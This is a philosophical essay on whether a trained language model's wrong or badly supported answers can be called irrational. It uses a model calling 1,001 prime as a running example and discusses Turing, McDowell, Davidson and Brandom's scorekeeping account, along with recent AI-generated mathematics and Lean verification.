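# Whether the outputs of trained AI systems can be judged rational or mistaken

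## Four ways an output can be called wrong

People often say that a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, "makes a mistake", "jumps to a conclusion" or "should have known better". When they say this of a person, they hold her to a standard and imply that she handled the reasons in front of her badly, not just that the result was unwelcome. Philosophers disagree about whether these words imply the same about a trained system, meaning an AI system whose behaviour comes from adjusting numerical parameters using data or reward. Such a system may really be able to reason badly, or "mistake" may just be a convenient label for a causal process that produced something nobody wanted.

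Take an invented example. Someone asks a system whether 1,001 is prime, and the reply is: "Yes. It is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it is prime." This is wrong, since 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13. But "wrong" could mean at least four things here:

1. Something broke. A memory chip flipped a bit, or a bug in the surrounding code corrupted the calculation.
2. The system missed its training target. Training pushed it towards some measurable result, such as predicting text or pleasing human raters, and the reply scores badly by that measure.
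3. The statement is false, or the reason given for it does not support it.
4. A thinker reasoned badly. The system had grounds for doubt, or at least no grounds for a flat "Yes", and concluded "Yes" anyway.

An output can be wrong in some of these ways but not in others. Suppose that the hardware and code work perfectly and that the system was trained only to predict how human text continues. Many people in a hurry would try only 2, 3 and 5. If the training text contains that mistake often enough, the reply is a good prediction of what people write, even though it is false and badly argued.

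A bad argument can also reach a true conclusion. If the system were asked the same question about 1,009 and gave the same reply, its conclusion would be true, because 1,009 is prime, but its argument would be just as bad. Proving that a number is prime by trial division requires trying every prime up to its square root. For 1,001 the square root is about 31.6, so there are eleven primes to try, and the reply mentions three. The shortcut works for every number from 2 to 48 and first fails at 49. It still provides some evidence above that, since 165 of the 265 numbers from 2 to 1,000 that pass all three tests are prime. Passing the tests therefore supports "quite possibly prime", but not "so it is prime".

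### Turing's two kinds of error

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) argued that the objection that machines cannot make mistakes confused two kinds of error. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers tend to ignore such faults and discuss "abstract machines", mathematical fictions that by definition never malfunction, and in that sense machines never err. An error of conclusion is a false proposition in the output. A machine that only typed "0 = 1" would make such an error every time, even with all its parts working, and a machine that drew general conclusions from observations would inevitably make one occasionally.

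Turing held that errors of conclusion arise only when the machine's output signals have a meaning attached to them. Without one, the reply about 1,001 is just a string of characters, which is neither true nor false. The people reading the printout can supply the meaning, so a machine can make an error of conclusion in Turing's sense even if it doesn't think.

Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" contains an example of a false answer that serves its purpose. In the imitation game, an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by typed questions alone. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the sample answer, given after about thirty seconds, is 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he later explains that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because perfect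 accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. If a machine gave that answer, the answer would be false, but the machine would be doing what its programmers wanted. He adds that a real fault would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of mistake.

It is harder to say that a trained system has malfunctioned, because "otherwise than designed" assumes a design, and nobody programmed a language model with a procedure for testing whether numbers are prime. Turing partly anticipated this problem, since he wanted his definition of a machine to allow for devices that work even though their builders, who used largely experimental methods, cannot satisfactorily describe how. The target such a device was trained on is the nearest thing it has to a specification.

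### How a trained system comes to produce an output

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. During training, a program feeds it passages of existing text, compares its probabilities with the token that follows, and slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a pre-trained model. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that success at this stage is measured by how closely the model's probabilities match the distribution of the training text. Training therefore favours a true picture of the world only so far as it helps prediction, and would favour a false but simpler one if that predicted the text better.

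Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further for some purpose. They may use more text, such as good answers to typical questions, and they may also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters to make outputs that earn a high reward more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate outputs, and developers use the ratings to train a separate reward model, then use its scores to train the language model. Raters can reward concision, elegance or truthfulness. According to Hofweber and colleagues' argument, rewarding truthfulness can turn some of the model's internal states into beliefs. In mathematics, the reward can come from a program that checks the final answer. Such a program would give full reward to the answer "prime" for 1,009, even if the argument before it was poor.

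The model still outputs only probabilities. To produce a reply, a program repeatedly draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Because of this process, called sampling, the same question can get different answers. Suppose that, after the question about 1,001, the model gives "No" a probability of 0.7 and "Yes" 0.3. About three users in ten will then get the wrong answer, even though the system's parameters make the right answer more likely. Once "Yes" is in the sequence, every later token depends on it, and a justification for "Yes" becomes likely to follow.

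Many current systems first produce a chain of thought, a text of intermediate steps generated by the same sampling as the answer. A longer chain gives the model room to try 7 before committing to "Yes". The chain also looks like a record of reasoning, but experiments are needed to find out how faithfully it reflects what determined the answer.

### Assessing a proof and assessing a prover

A proof is valid or invalid no matter who wrote it. Saying that someone reasoned well, however, assesses an act or a state of mind, and so depends on how they reached the result. A student who copies a valid proof from a book without understanding it hands in a valid proof but has not reasoned well. A careful detective misled by planted evidence may reason well but reach a false conclusion.

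Recent AI-generated mathematics provides many products on which to test this distinction. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an unreleased internal model. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Because the error was in the text, OpenAI could withdraw the papers without knowing how the model had made it.

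Many of the other manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results have a complete Lean certificate. According to the newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a cluster without Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), expects most results in the rest of the unchecked material to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

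A certificate doesn't fully verify even the product. Lean confirms that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote that, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed this for OpenAI's results. The formal proof can also differ from the written one. In September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean verification. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the verification does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution. OpenAI suggests that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, in which case Lean checked a different proof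 from the one mathematicians were reading.

Lean provides no evidence about the act of producing a proof. It runs the same check on a proof by a professor, a proof by a language model and a proof that a random search happened to hit on. The check does not depend on whether anyone understood the proof or took one line to support the next. Other evidence about how the model worked is scarce. Only ten of the proofs come with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts, according to Leech and colleagues, who object to OpenAI's calling these summaries "reasoning traces". One could still reasonably argue that no system could produce hundreds of research-level proofs without reasoning. But inferring the nature of the process from the quality of the proofs requires a premise about what else could have produced them, which a Lean certificate does not supply.

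OpenAI has separated responsibility from authorship. In a statement about an earlier release of ten results, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack*, the company wrote that its staff "take responsibility for their correctness" while the arguments came from its system. If a sign error had turned up in those results, the company would have had to answer for it, but whether anyone had reasoned badly would still have been an open question.

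### Rational, irrational, arational

Part of the difficulty is that "rational" has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, which Hofweber and colleagues call deflationary, a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do, so a language model qualifies just by hitting its training target. In the stronger sense, which they call representational, a system is rational if its behaviour arises in the proper way from internal states, such as beliefs, that represent the world. The fourth verdict on the 1,001 reply is a substantial claim only in this stronger sense.

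In the representational sense, something can fail to be rational in two ways, which Hofweber and colleagues illustrate with a person who holds contradictory beliefs and a toaster. The person is irrational because norms of rationality apply to her and she fails to meet them. The toaster is arational because those norms don't apply to it. If it burns the bread, it is faulty but not unreasonable. Calling a system irrational therefore implies that it is the kind of thing that could have responded better to its reasons.

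A norm, in this usage, is a standard by which something counts as correct or incorrect, as opposed to a regularity in what happens. Turing drew a similar distinction between rules of conduct, which are precepts one can act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights", and laws of behaviour, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. A driver who runs a red light has broken the rule, but the rule still stands. If the pinched man does not squeak, he has done nothing wrong, and the supposed law needs revising.

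Norms of rationality also differ in what they require. Coherence norms govern how beliefs fit together. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not must change at least one of those beliefs, but the norms need not determine which. The reply that 1,001 is prime does not contradict itself, so taken alone it breaks no coherence norm. But suppose the same system then states that 7 × 143 = 1,001. If both outputs express beliefs, and the system also has the ordinary belief about what a prime is, those beliefs are incoherent. Giving up the belief about the multiplication would restore coherence just as well as giving up the belief that 1,001 is prime.

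A norm of responding to reasons favours giving up "prime". The multiplication is conclusive evidence and the three failed divisions are weak evidence, so a thinker ought to follow the multiplication. Norms of this sort require a belief to fit the evidence and, in a more demanding form, require the thinker to hold it because of the evidence. Someone with a fully consistent conspiracy theory can satisfy every coherence norm and still badly violate these. They are also harder to apply to a machine than coherence norms, since one has to know what the output depended on. Hofweber and colleagues confine themselves to coherence as the simplest case, and even firmly establishing that coherence norms apply to language models would leave open whether a language model can respond to reasons.

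### The question and four accounts

When a trained system's output is false or badly supported, can the system itself have failed to meet norms of rationality? Or do those norms apply only to the output, while the system, like a toaster, is neither rational nor irrational? The answer may differ between systems and between norms. It depends on what makes something subject to rational assessment, and philosophers have offered at least four accounts of that.

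For John McDowell, rational assessment belongs to what Wilfrid Sellars called the space of reasons, where we understand something by what justifies it. Human beings enter that space by learning to respond to reasons through their upbringing. Robert Brandom bases rational assessment on social practice, so the reply about 1,001 would be the system's own failure only if the system could make a claim and become answerable for it to others. On an account based on function, the assessment depends on whether training selected the system's internal states for being true. If it did, a false state fails at its function. On the interpretive account, a system can be assessed as rational or mistaken if treating it as having beliefs and acting on reasons makes good enough sense of its behaviour as a whole, including its output when someone asks it to try 7.

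## McDowell's distinction between explanation by reasons and explanation by law

McDowell took the phrase "space of reasons" from Sellars's (1956) *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, in a discussion of what it takes for someone who says "This is green" to express knowledge. Sellars thinks she needs a reliable tendency to say it when, and only when, she is looking at something green in good light. This reliability gives her words authority, because other people can infer from them that something green is there. She must also recognise that authority herself, by knowing that her saying "This is green" in normal conditions is a good sign of something green. Sellars calls the view that reliability alone is enough the "thermometer view".

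According to Sellars, when we call a state knowledge, we place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people back up their claims and can be asked to do so, rather than describe it empirically. He also argues that following a rule takes more than showing a regularity, since otherwise thunder would follow a rule by coming after lightning. Someone who follows a rule acts partly because she knows or believes that the circumstances are of a certain kind. For example, a child might say "not prime" whenever she sees a number above 5 that ends in 5. If the final digit merely triggers the words, she conforms to a rule about divisibility without following it. She follows the rule if she says them because she takes the digit to show that 5 divides the number.

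Sellars's requirement seems to lead to a regress. To know that his reports are reliable, a speaker needs earlier observations, which seem to need earlier knowledge of reliability, and so on. Sellars replies that the speaker can now remember past episodes and use them as evidence, even if he didn't know at the time what he was observing. A speaker can therefore gain knowledge through a long period of acquiring verbal habits, even though he had none in the early stages.

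McDowell thinks the point applies well beyond knowledge. McDowell (1998), in *The Constitutive Ideal of Rationality*, notes that Sellars's own examples include thinking of a celestial city, which nobody could know to exist. On this reading, the space of reasons contains every state that uses concepts to represent things as being some way, including false beliefs. The belief that 1,001 is prime isn't knowledge, but we can still ask what supports it. As Dimitrakos (2020) points out in *Integrating first and second nature*, McDowell also doubts that placing something in the space of reasons contrasts with describing it empirically. McDowell thinks making sense of people is one way of finding out how things are.

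### Davidson on rationality and the mind

McDowell draws heavily on Donald Davidson, who argued that rationality is constitutive of the mental, meaning that something counts as having a mind only if it meets certain rational standards.

The argument starts from how we work out what someone thinks. Suppose a girl says that 1,001 is prime. We conclude that she believes it is prime, but only because we assume she means by "prime" what we mean. If she also calls 9, 15 and 21 prime and says that 2 isn't, we should probably conclude that she means "odd". We have to settle her beliefs, meanings and desires together, and we revise our guesses when a different combination makes better sense of her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* explains, "better" here means better by the standards of rationality. We try to find her consistent, mostly right and pursuing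 things worth wanting.

Davidson accepts that physical measurements also depend on one another, so interdependence alone doesn't make minds special. But no ideal of rationality guides a physicist who assigns a mass to an object. He concludes that no strict laws, meaning laws without exceptions, can connect mental states with physical ones.

This is hard to turn into a proof. Jaegwon Kim tried by letting M1 be the state of believing both that p and that p implies q, and M2 the belief that q. According to Kim, the rational principle M1 → M2 holds necessarily, because we could make no sense of someone in M1 who lacked M2. Suppose that strict laws paired each mental state with a physical one, so that M1 ↔ P1 and M2 ↔ P2. By substitution, we could then derive the physical law P1 → P2 from the rational principle, or the principle from the law. But physical laws could have been different and the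 rational principle could not, so on Kim's reading, Davidson rejects the pairing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two weaknesses in this argument. The substitution is controversial when necessity is at issue, and Davidson also denied that strict laws connect mental states with one another. People sometimes fail to draw an obvious conclusion, so we could just as well reject M1 → M2 instead of the pairing.

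Davidson's view leaves room for mistakes. On a strong reading, interpreters should maximise agreement with the person they interpret, while on a weaker one they need only minimise errors that they can't explain. A girl who tries 2, 3 and 5 and then gives up makes an error that is easy to explain. Even the weaker reading excludes a mind that is irrational most of the time, because we can only identify a belief as mistaken if the beliefs around it mostly make sense.

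Davidson linked his argument to W. V. Quine's thesis that incompatible translations of a person's words can fit all the evidence, with no fact to decide between them. McDowell rejects this link because he worries that it makes beliefs sound less factual than physical states.

### The argument in steps

In "Functionalism and Anomalous Monism", McDowell turned Davidson's point into a contrast between two kinds of explanation. Macdonald, in *The Two Natures*, quotes the central passages. In his best-known book, *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell used the contrast to draw a conclusion about nature. Taken together, the argument goes roughly like this:

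1. When we explain people's thoughts and actions by their beliefs and desires, we show that those thoughts and actions are as they rationally ought to be, or nearly so.
2. When we explain something by law, we show that it is an instance of how things generally happen.
3. What someone rationally ought to think doesn't follow from what people generally think.
4. So we can't restate explanation by reasons as explanation by law.
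5. The concepts of belief and desire belong to explanation by reasons. A description of someone purely in terms of laws therefore leaves out her beliefs as beliefs.
6. Human beings have beliefs and are wholly natural. So there is more to nature than explanation by law can capture.

A teacher could explain a student's answer about 1,001 in both ways. She might say that students who are short of time usually stop after three tests. Or she might say that this student had ruled out three factors and thought that was enough. Both explanations can be true, but only the second shows why the conclusion looked right to the student, and therefore what the student should reconsider. The phrase "or nearly so" in step 1 lets us explain bad reasoning by reasons too.

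Step 4 is the most questionable. If nearly everyone concluded that 1,001 was prime after three tests, the conclusion would be typical but still unwarranted, so "rational" can't mean "typical". But a naturalist might have a better definition. Papineau (1999) accepts that there are true statements about how people ought to judge and argues that naturalists can account for them as easily as anyone else. Sellars himself was a scientific realist who explained thoughts by their functional roles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*. So one can accept the space of reasons without accepting everything McDowell concludes from it.

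### Between bald naturalism and a supernatural reason

Wright (1996), in *Human Nature*, describes the difficulty as finding a place for meaning and norms in a world that natural science can fully describe. Eliminativists say that talk of meaning and norms represents nothing real. Supporters of what McDowell calls bald naturalism are more conservative. They keep such talk and try to reconstruct it in scientific terms, which is impossible according to step 4.

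McDowell calls the opposite extreme rampant platonism. Rampant platonists think that facts about what counts as a reason for what lie outside nature and are fixed independently of anything human. McDowell finds this mysterious, because it would then be a lucky accident that an animal species can detect these facts. He thinks both sides go wrong by equating nature with what falls under natural law. If we give up that equation, we can say that responding to reasons is natural even though laws don't capture it.

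McDowell explains this with the idea of "second nature". The thesis chapter *Cogito and Homo sapiens* recounts that he starts from Aristotle's account of ethics, in which ethical demands exist whether or not we notice them, and a decent upbringing opens our eyes to them. McDowell extends this to reasons of every kind and calls the process *Bildung*, a German word for upbringing or formation. Its central element is learning a language. In a passage that Dimitrakos quotes, McDowell describes language as a store of "historically accumulated wisdom about what is a reason for what". A child who learns the word "prime" properly also learns what counts for and against calling a number prime.

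McDowell insists that nothing about responding to reasons is supernatural. In his replies to critics at a Münster colloquium, published in *Reason and Nature* (edited by Willaschek, 2000), he compares coming to respond to reasons with puberty, since both are part of how human beings normally mature. He claims to have a more satisfying way out of the puzzle than bald naturalism, but not to have refuted it.

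McDowell also allows that an explanation by reasons can be causal. If a student answers that 1,001 isn't prime because she found that 7 divides it, her finding can be both the reason for her answer and a cause of it. He follows Bertrand Russell in thinking that law-governed processes, rather than causation, organise the scientific picture of the world. Finding the cause of someone's answer therefore doesn't show that she had no reason for it.

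A belief and a desire can cause a person's movement without being the person's reason for it, even if they would make sense of it as an action. Davidson imagines a climber who wants to get rid of the man sharing his rope and believes that jiggling the rope would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that he jiggles the rope by accident. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he didn't act on them.

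McDowell is less settled on how reasons relate to law. Davidson held that every mental event that causes something physical also has a physical description that brings it under a law. In the Münster volume, McDowell asks how an action could count as free if that were so. He says the simplest response would be to deny that everything falls under law, but he admits that he would then have more to explain, since laws very plausibly govern the bodily machinery that lets us think.

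### Experience as excuse and as justification

McDowell uses second nature mainly to explain how experience can support beliefs. Thinking about the world must be answerable to the world, apparently through the senses. But the world affects the senses through natural events, such as light stimulating a nerve. If natural events belong only to the realm of law, they can't count for or against a belief. Sellars calls the attempt to treat them as reasons anyway the Myth of the Given.

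In a passage that Jerry Fodor quotes in his London Review of Books review of *Mind and World*, McDowell complains that the Given offers "exculpations where we wanted justifications". Suppose a blow to the head leaves a man convinced that 1,001 isn't prime. We can't blame him for this belief, but the blow gives him no reason to hold it, even though it is true. If a woman divides 1,001 by 7 on a calculator and sees 143 on the display, what she sees gives her a reason to believe that 1,001 isn't prime.

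On McDowell's account, her experience involves concepts from the start, rather than beginning as a bare sensation to which she adds concepts later. The content of her experience is that the display reads 143, which is what she would judge if she accepted what she saw. The concepts she actively uses in judging also come into play when she sees, without her choosing. She acquired them as part of her second nature, so her experience can be a natural event and also give her a reason.

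People can even be answerable for experiences they don't choose. McDowell imagines someone disillusioned by the Salem witch trials who reproaches himself for having seen certain women as witches. The man couldn't help seeing them that way, but he accepts responsibility for having had a concept that led him to do so.

Davidson avoids the problem by denying that beliefs have to answer to sensory impressions at all. McDowell objects that this doesn't explain why it seems so obvious that they do. Fodor asks what is supposed to be wrong with a purely causal account of perception, whose details psychologists are already working out. He can dismiss the example of the blow to the head by saying that a blow is the wrong sort of cause, since it might have produced the same conviction about any number. To show that even a reliable cause is not enough, McDowell needs Sellars's further demand that the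 thinker herself be able to recognise what supports her belief, and someone who accepts the thermometer view will see no need for that demand.

### Is second nature an explanation?

According to *Autonomy as Second Nature* (2008), McDowell offers no theory of what second nature is or how we acquire it, only Aristotle's account of character as a reassuring model. At Münster, four critics asked him what unites the nature that laws govern with the nature that upbringing produces. He declined to give a substantial answer and replied that the two need only have in common that neither is "spooky", since he was trying to relieve a particular philosophical worry, not build a theory.

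Dimitrakos thinks this is too weak a defence now that the human sciences study thinking too. A sociologist can explain why a community finds an argument convincing without asking whether the argument is good. Dimitrakos proposes that even if scientists succeed in explaining why people hold the beliefs they do, we might still be unable to do without normative concepts.

Paul Bartha and Steven Savitt go further and call McDowell's position untenable. They argue that second nature must interact with the physical environment, so it must belong to the realm of law as well as to the space of reasons, which means the two realms aren't separate. *Cogito and Homo sapiens* replies that they confuse what makes reasoning possible with what reasoning is. Laws govern the eyes and the brain, and we couldn't reason without either, but it doesn't follow that we can learn from those laws what is a good reason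 for what.

Wright makes nearly the opposite complaint, that McDowell hasn't done enough to exclude rampant platonism. A rampant platonist can agree that ordinary upbringing awakens our ability to detect reasons, even if the reasons exist outside nature. The same thesis author answers that McDowell never set out to refute rampant platonism. This is a fair account of McDowell's aims, but if the appeal to upbringing is compatible with such different views of reasons, it doesn't tell us which features of an upbringing make someone responsive to reasons. McDowell grants that a dog trained to roll over has acquired a second nature, so training can't be enough to produce that responsiveness.

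McDowell also conceded at Münster that *Mind and World* had treated everything outside the space of reasons as more uniform than it is. Much animal behaviour makes sense to us without our bringing it under a law. He now draws the line between explanation by reasons and every other kind of explanation. Macdonald thinks this weakens the case for keeping science out of the space of reasons. Biologists explain organs by their functions, and an organ can fail to perform its function, so biology arguably already contains norms. A similar explanation might cover rational norms. Macdonald expects the reply that the two kinds of norm are different. One difference is that a thinker can reflect on whether she has met a rational norm, whereas a heart can't reflect on whether it is pumping as it should. McDowell says his claim remains plausible on a broader conception of science, but he says little in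 these replies about why.

### What the distinction implies for a trained system

McDowell developed these arguments about human beings, before today's language models existed. Applying them to a trained system is therefore an inference, which others have started to make. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) refers to McDowell while arguing that a model's internal representations, which depend on arbitrary training data, need not represent only the real world.

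We can fairly safely infer that accuracy isn't enough for rationality, since a system could classify every number up to a million correctly and still be like Sellars's thermometer. Inaccuracy isn't enough for irrationality either. Imitation of hurried writers and an unlucky draw in sampling may explain the reply about 1,001 by showing that it is the sort of thing that happens. That explanation leaves open whether the system also took three failed divisions to be sufficient grounds for its answer.

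For McDowell, rational norms apply to all and only the things that have beliefs. A trained system without conceptual capacities has no belief about 1,001, so it can't have a badly supported one. Readers can still call its sentence false, as Turing's account allows, but the system is arational. If the system does have conceptual capacities, its wrong answer can be a case of bad reasoning.

Macdonald reports that, for McDowell, someone subject to reasons must be able to think critically about them, for example by weighing the evidence and checking whether her beliefs fit together. Otherwise a reason affects her only as a cause does. Suppose a system says that 1,001 is prime, a user types "7 × 143 = 1,001", and the system replies that 1,001 isn't prime after all. The user's message helped cause this reply by changing the probabilities of the system's next words. If McDowell is right that reasons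 can be causes, the message could also be the system's reason for the reply. But to be a reason, the message must do more than cause the reply. The system must take the multiplication as counting against its first answer.

McDowell's account of experience also requires that beliefs, at least those about the physical world, be answerable to experiences that already involve concepts. Camera images that merely alter a system's internal states would have the same problem as the Given. This condition may not affect the answer about 1,001, since nobody needs to observe the world to factor a number.

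Training might itself be an upbringing. McDowell makes learning a language central to acquiring reason, and he thinks of a language as a store of what earlier generations learned about reasons. Language models train on an enormous amount of that store. Sellars also allows that habits that aren't yet knowledge can lead to knowledge later. And since McDowell doesn't say in detail how *Bildung* works, he names no required step that training leaves out.

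McDowell describes *Bildung* as developing the potential of a normal human organism. Nothing in McDowell suggests that learning to predict text would by itself produce someone who cares whether a conclusion follows. But he discusses human maturation to show that human reason isn't supernatural. It would take a further argument to show that nothing could come to respond to reasons in another way.

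McDowell's remarks on who counts as a thinker are more open than his remarks on upbringing. In the Münster replies he says that our idea of a thinker starts from ourselves and the people we can talk with, and extends as far as mutual understanding can take us. He admits that this gives no sharp boundary. A system that people talk with every day is an obvious candidate for a borderline case, although whether the understanding is mutual is part of the dispute. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) say that deep disagreements about language and cognition lie behind the wider dispute between those who credit these models with human-like capacities and those who see shallow pattern matching. If they are right, even a perfect record on prime numbers wouldn't settle whether the system is a thinker in McDowell's sense.

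## Whether trained systems can undertake commitments

Robert Brandom, like McDowell, takes the idea of a space of reasons from Sellars. He focuses on how speakers treat one another when they make and challenge claims, rather than on a thinker's upbringing, as McDowell does. For him, a bad answer is the speaker's own failure only if the speaker has become answerable for it. So we have to ask whether a language model claimed anything before we ask whether it reasoned badly about 1,001.

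### Commitment, entitlement and the score

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the main statement of his view, Brandom explains the meaning of a claim by its place in reasoning rather than by a mental picture of what the claim is about. Someone who says that a wire is made wholly of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made wholly of aluminium. Understanding "copper" means knowing what such claims imply and exclude. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) divides this knowledge into what follows from a claim, what would be evidence for it, and what is incompatible with it. Each of these depends on what else one accepts. For example, "It's red" is a reason to think a fruit is ripe if one accepts that it is a raspberry, but a reason to think it is unripe if one accepts that it is a blackberry.

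A speaker who makes a claim undertakes a commitment. She becomes responsible for defending the claim if someone asks for reasons, and she licenses her hearers to use it as a premise. She can undertake this commitment without being entitled to the claim, as when a student correctly guesses that 1,009 is prime.

In what Brandom calls scorekeeping, each person in a conversation keeps a running record of what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to say. The record includes the consequences of a speaker's claims, because she is committed to them whether or not she has drawn them. A hearer can work out some of these consequences from facts the speaker doesn't know. If two of the speaker's commitments are incompatible, she can't be entitled to both, and she has to give one up or explain the conflict away.

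The scorekeeper has commitments too. When a teacher says that a student knows that 1,001 isn't prime, he attributes a commitment to the student, treats her as entitled to it, and takes on the same commitment himself.

Nobody can acquire these standings alone. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, retell Brandom's example of someone who considers herself a good chess player. She has that standing only if the people she regards as good players agree, so it depends on mutual recognition.

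Brandom contrasts speakers with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red!" whenever it sees something red. Like Sellars's thermometer, the parrot is only a reliable indicator. Anyone who knows it is reliable can infer from its squawk that something red is nearby. When a person says the same words, her hearers can use what she says as a premise, not just the fact that she said it. They can also criticize her for contradicting herself if she later calls the same thing green.

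### What a speaker would owe for the 1,001 reply

Suppose a student, rather than a machine, is asked whether 1,001 is prime and answers, "Yes. It is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it is prime." She has explicitly committed herself to the claims that 1,001 is prime and that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. Her "so" also commits her to the inference that a number of this size is prime if it passes these three tests. She is also committed to many claims she didn't mention, such as that 7 doesn't divide 1,001 and that 1,001 coins can't be laid out in seven equal rows.

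A friend then shows her that 7 × 143 = 1,001. She can dispute the multiplication, but it is easy to check, since 7 × 140 is 980 and 7 × 3 is 21. Once she accepts it, she has to withdraw the claim that 1,001 is prime. She can keep what she said about 2, 3 and 5, which is true, but she has to stop relying on the inference that led from it to a false conclusion. Otherwise she will make the same mistake about 1,003, which is 17 × 59. If she has passed her answer on to a classmate, he is no longer entitled to rely on it, and she ought to tell him.

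A different objection would require her to retract less. If her friend had pointed out only that 49 passes the same three tests but is 7 × 7, she would have to give up the inference, but not yet the claim that 1,001 is prime. She could look for a better argument, and she would have found one if the number had been 1,009, which is prime.

The student's reply is faulty even before anyone objects, because it is stronger than its support. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies Brandom's account to overclaiming in text from language models. A reader who takes a model's flat "Yes" at face value will treat the matter as settled and draw further conclusions from it. The student's friend can at least come back to her, but nobody will ever hold the model to account for those conclusions.

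### The case for keeping systems out

Brandom rejects regularism, the view that following a rule is just behaving in a regular way. He objects that regularists can't distinguish what someone does from what she ought to do. For example, a system might answer "prime" for every number above 5 that isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. It would then call 1,001 prime, although 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13. If the system's rule is simply the pattern in its behaviour, this reply follows the rule perfectly and is not a mistake. Calling it a mistake requires a standard that the behaviour can fail to meet, and more of the same behaviour can't supply one. Saul Kripke raised a related problem for machines in general.

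The opposite view, that people follow rules by consulting explicit statements of them, also fails, because applying each rule would require another rule, and so on without end. *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* (Sambrotta, 2026) explains that Brandom avoids this regress by locating norms in a social practice, whose members treat some performances as correct and others as incorrect, mostly without stating a rule.

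The article that Sambrotta defends in his commentary applies this to training. Adults who correct a child learning to speak treat her as answerable for what she said, whereas pre-training only makes a model better at assigning probabilities to words. According to the article, fine-tuning on human ratings doesn't change this, because the model still learns statistical associations and not the norms of inference. Sambrotta describes the difference as one between initiating someone into a practice and calibrating a system to reproduce its regularities, so better calibration would make the imitation closer without making the system a participant.

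This argument's claim about what models learn is weaker than its claim that nobody treats the model as answerable while training it. When training rewards a model only for correct answers in arithmetic, the reward depends on the arithmetic, not on which words usually follow the question. Even a model trained purely to predict text might do so partly through an internal procedure that tests for factors.

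Sparrow and Flenady start from a view that most writers on AI ethics share, that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does. Brandom thinks that making a claim is an act, and that speakers are responsible for their claims as they are for their other acts. If both views are right, a machine can't make claims, and it can't give testimony by telling people things as a witness does.

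Sparrow and Flenady deny that machines are responsible because, they argue, responsibility makes sense only where remorse and punishment do, and people recognise remorse in faces, voices and bodies. Nobody would know how to check a claim that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse. They concede that this reasoning is controversial, but their larger argument works with any other reason for holding that machines aren't responsible.

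Sparrow and Flenady call the result a testimony gap. On their view, a machine's output is worthless as testimony unless a human being vouches for it. People can still rely on it as they would on the parrot's squawk, after observing over time that it matches the facts, but then they are responsible for relying on it. OpenAI's staff did something like vouching when they took responsibility for the correctness of their system's proofs. Someone who vouches for an output can't answer a challenge just by citing the machine. In McDowell's terms, that would be an exculpation where the challenger wanted a justification. The person vouching needs grounds for trusting the machine, such as its record, and her community has to accept that she is in a position to judge. The community can always change its mind, so Sparrow and Flenady think people can plaster over the gap but never close it.

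The gap matters much less when an output includes a way to check it. If a system replies that 1,001 isn't prime because it is 7 × 143, a reader can do the multiplication and believe the result on her own authority. Nobody has to vouch for it, and the machine doesn't have to be responsible for it. Sparrow and Flenady say that AI outputs lack conceptual content altogether, but this reader relies on what the words mean in English. Their argument works better for a plain "Yes, it is prime", which a reader has to take on trust unless she tests the number herself.

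Moral responsibility is also very different from responsibility for a claim. Sparrow and Flenady point out that people can feel shame at missing an obvious detail, and that professionals can be formally punished for serious errors. But when a teacher asks a seven-year-old why she thinks 1,001 is prime, he is relying on her ability to look for reasons and change her answer, and it matters little whether she would suffer for getting it wrong. It would take a further argument to show that only those who can suffer for their errors can owe reasons for their claims.

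Brandom also ties claims to action. He describes a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run. The child doesn't grasp what the words mean. Sparrow and Flenady make a similar point about ChatGPT, which, when they wrote, could sometimes report that red things are coloured but couldn't stop at a red light, or bear responsibility for failing to stop. Driverless cars already stop at red lights, so the inability to stop is only a matter of what engineers have connected the model to. But connecting a language model to a car wouldn't make anyone readier to blame the model for running a red light, so this argument also depends on responsibility.

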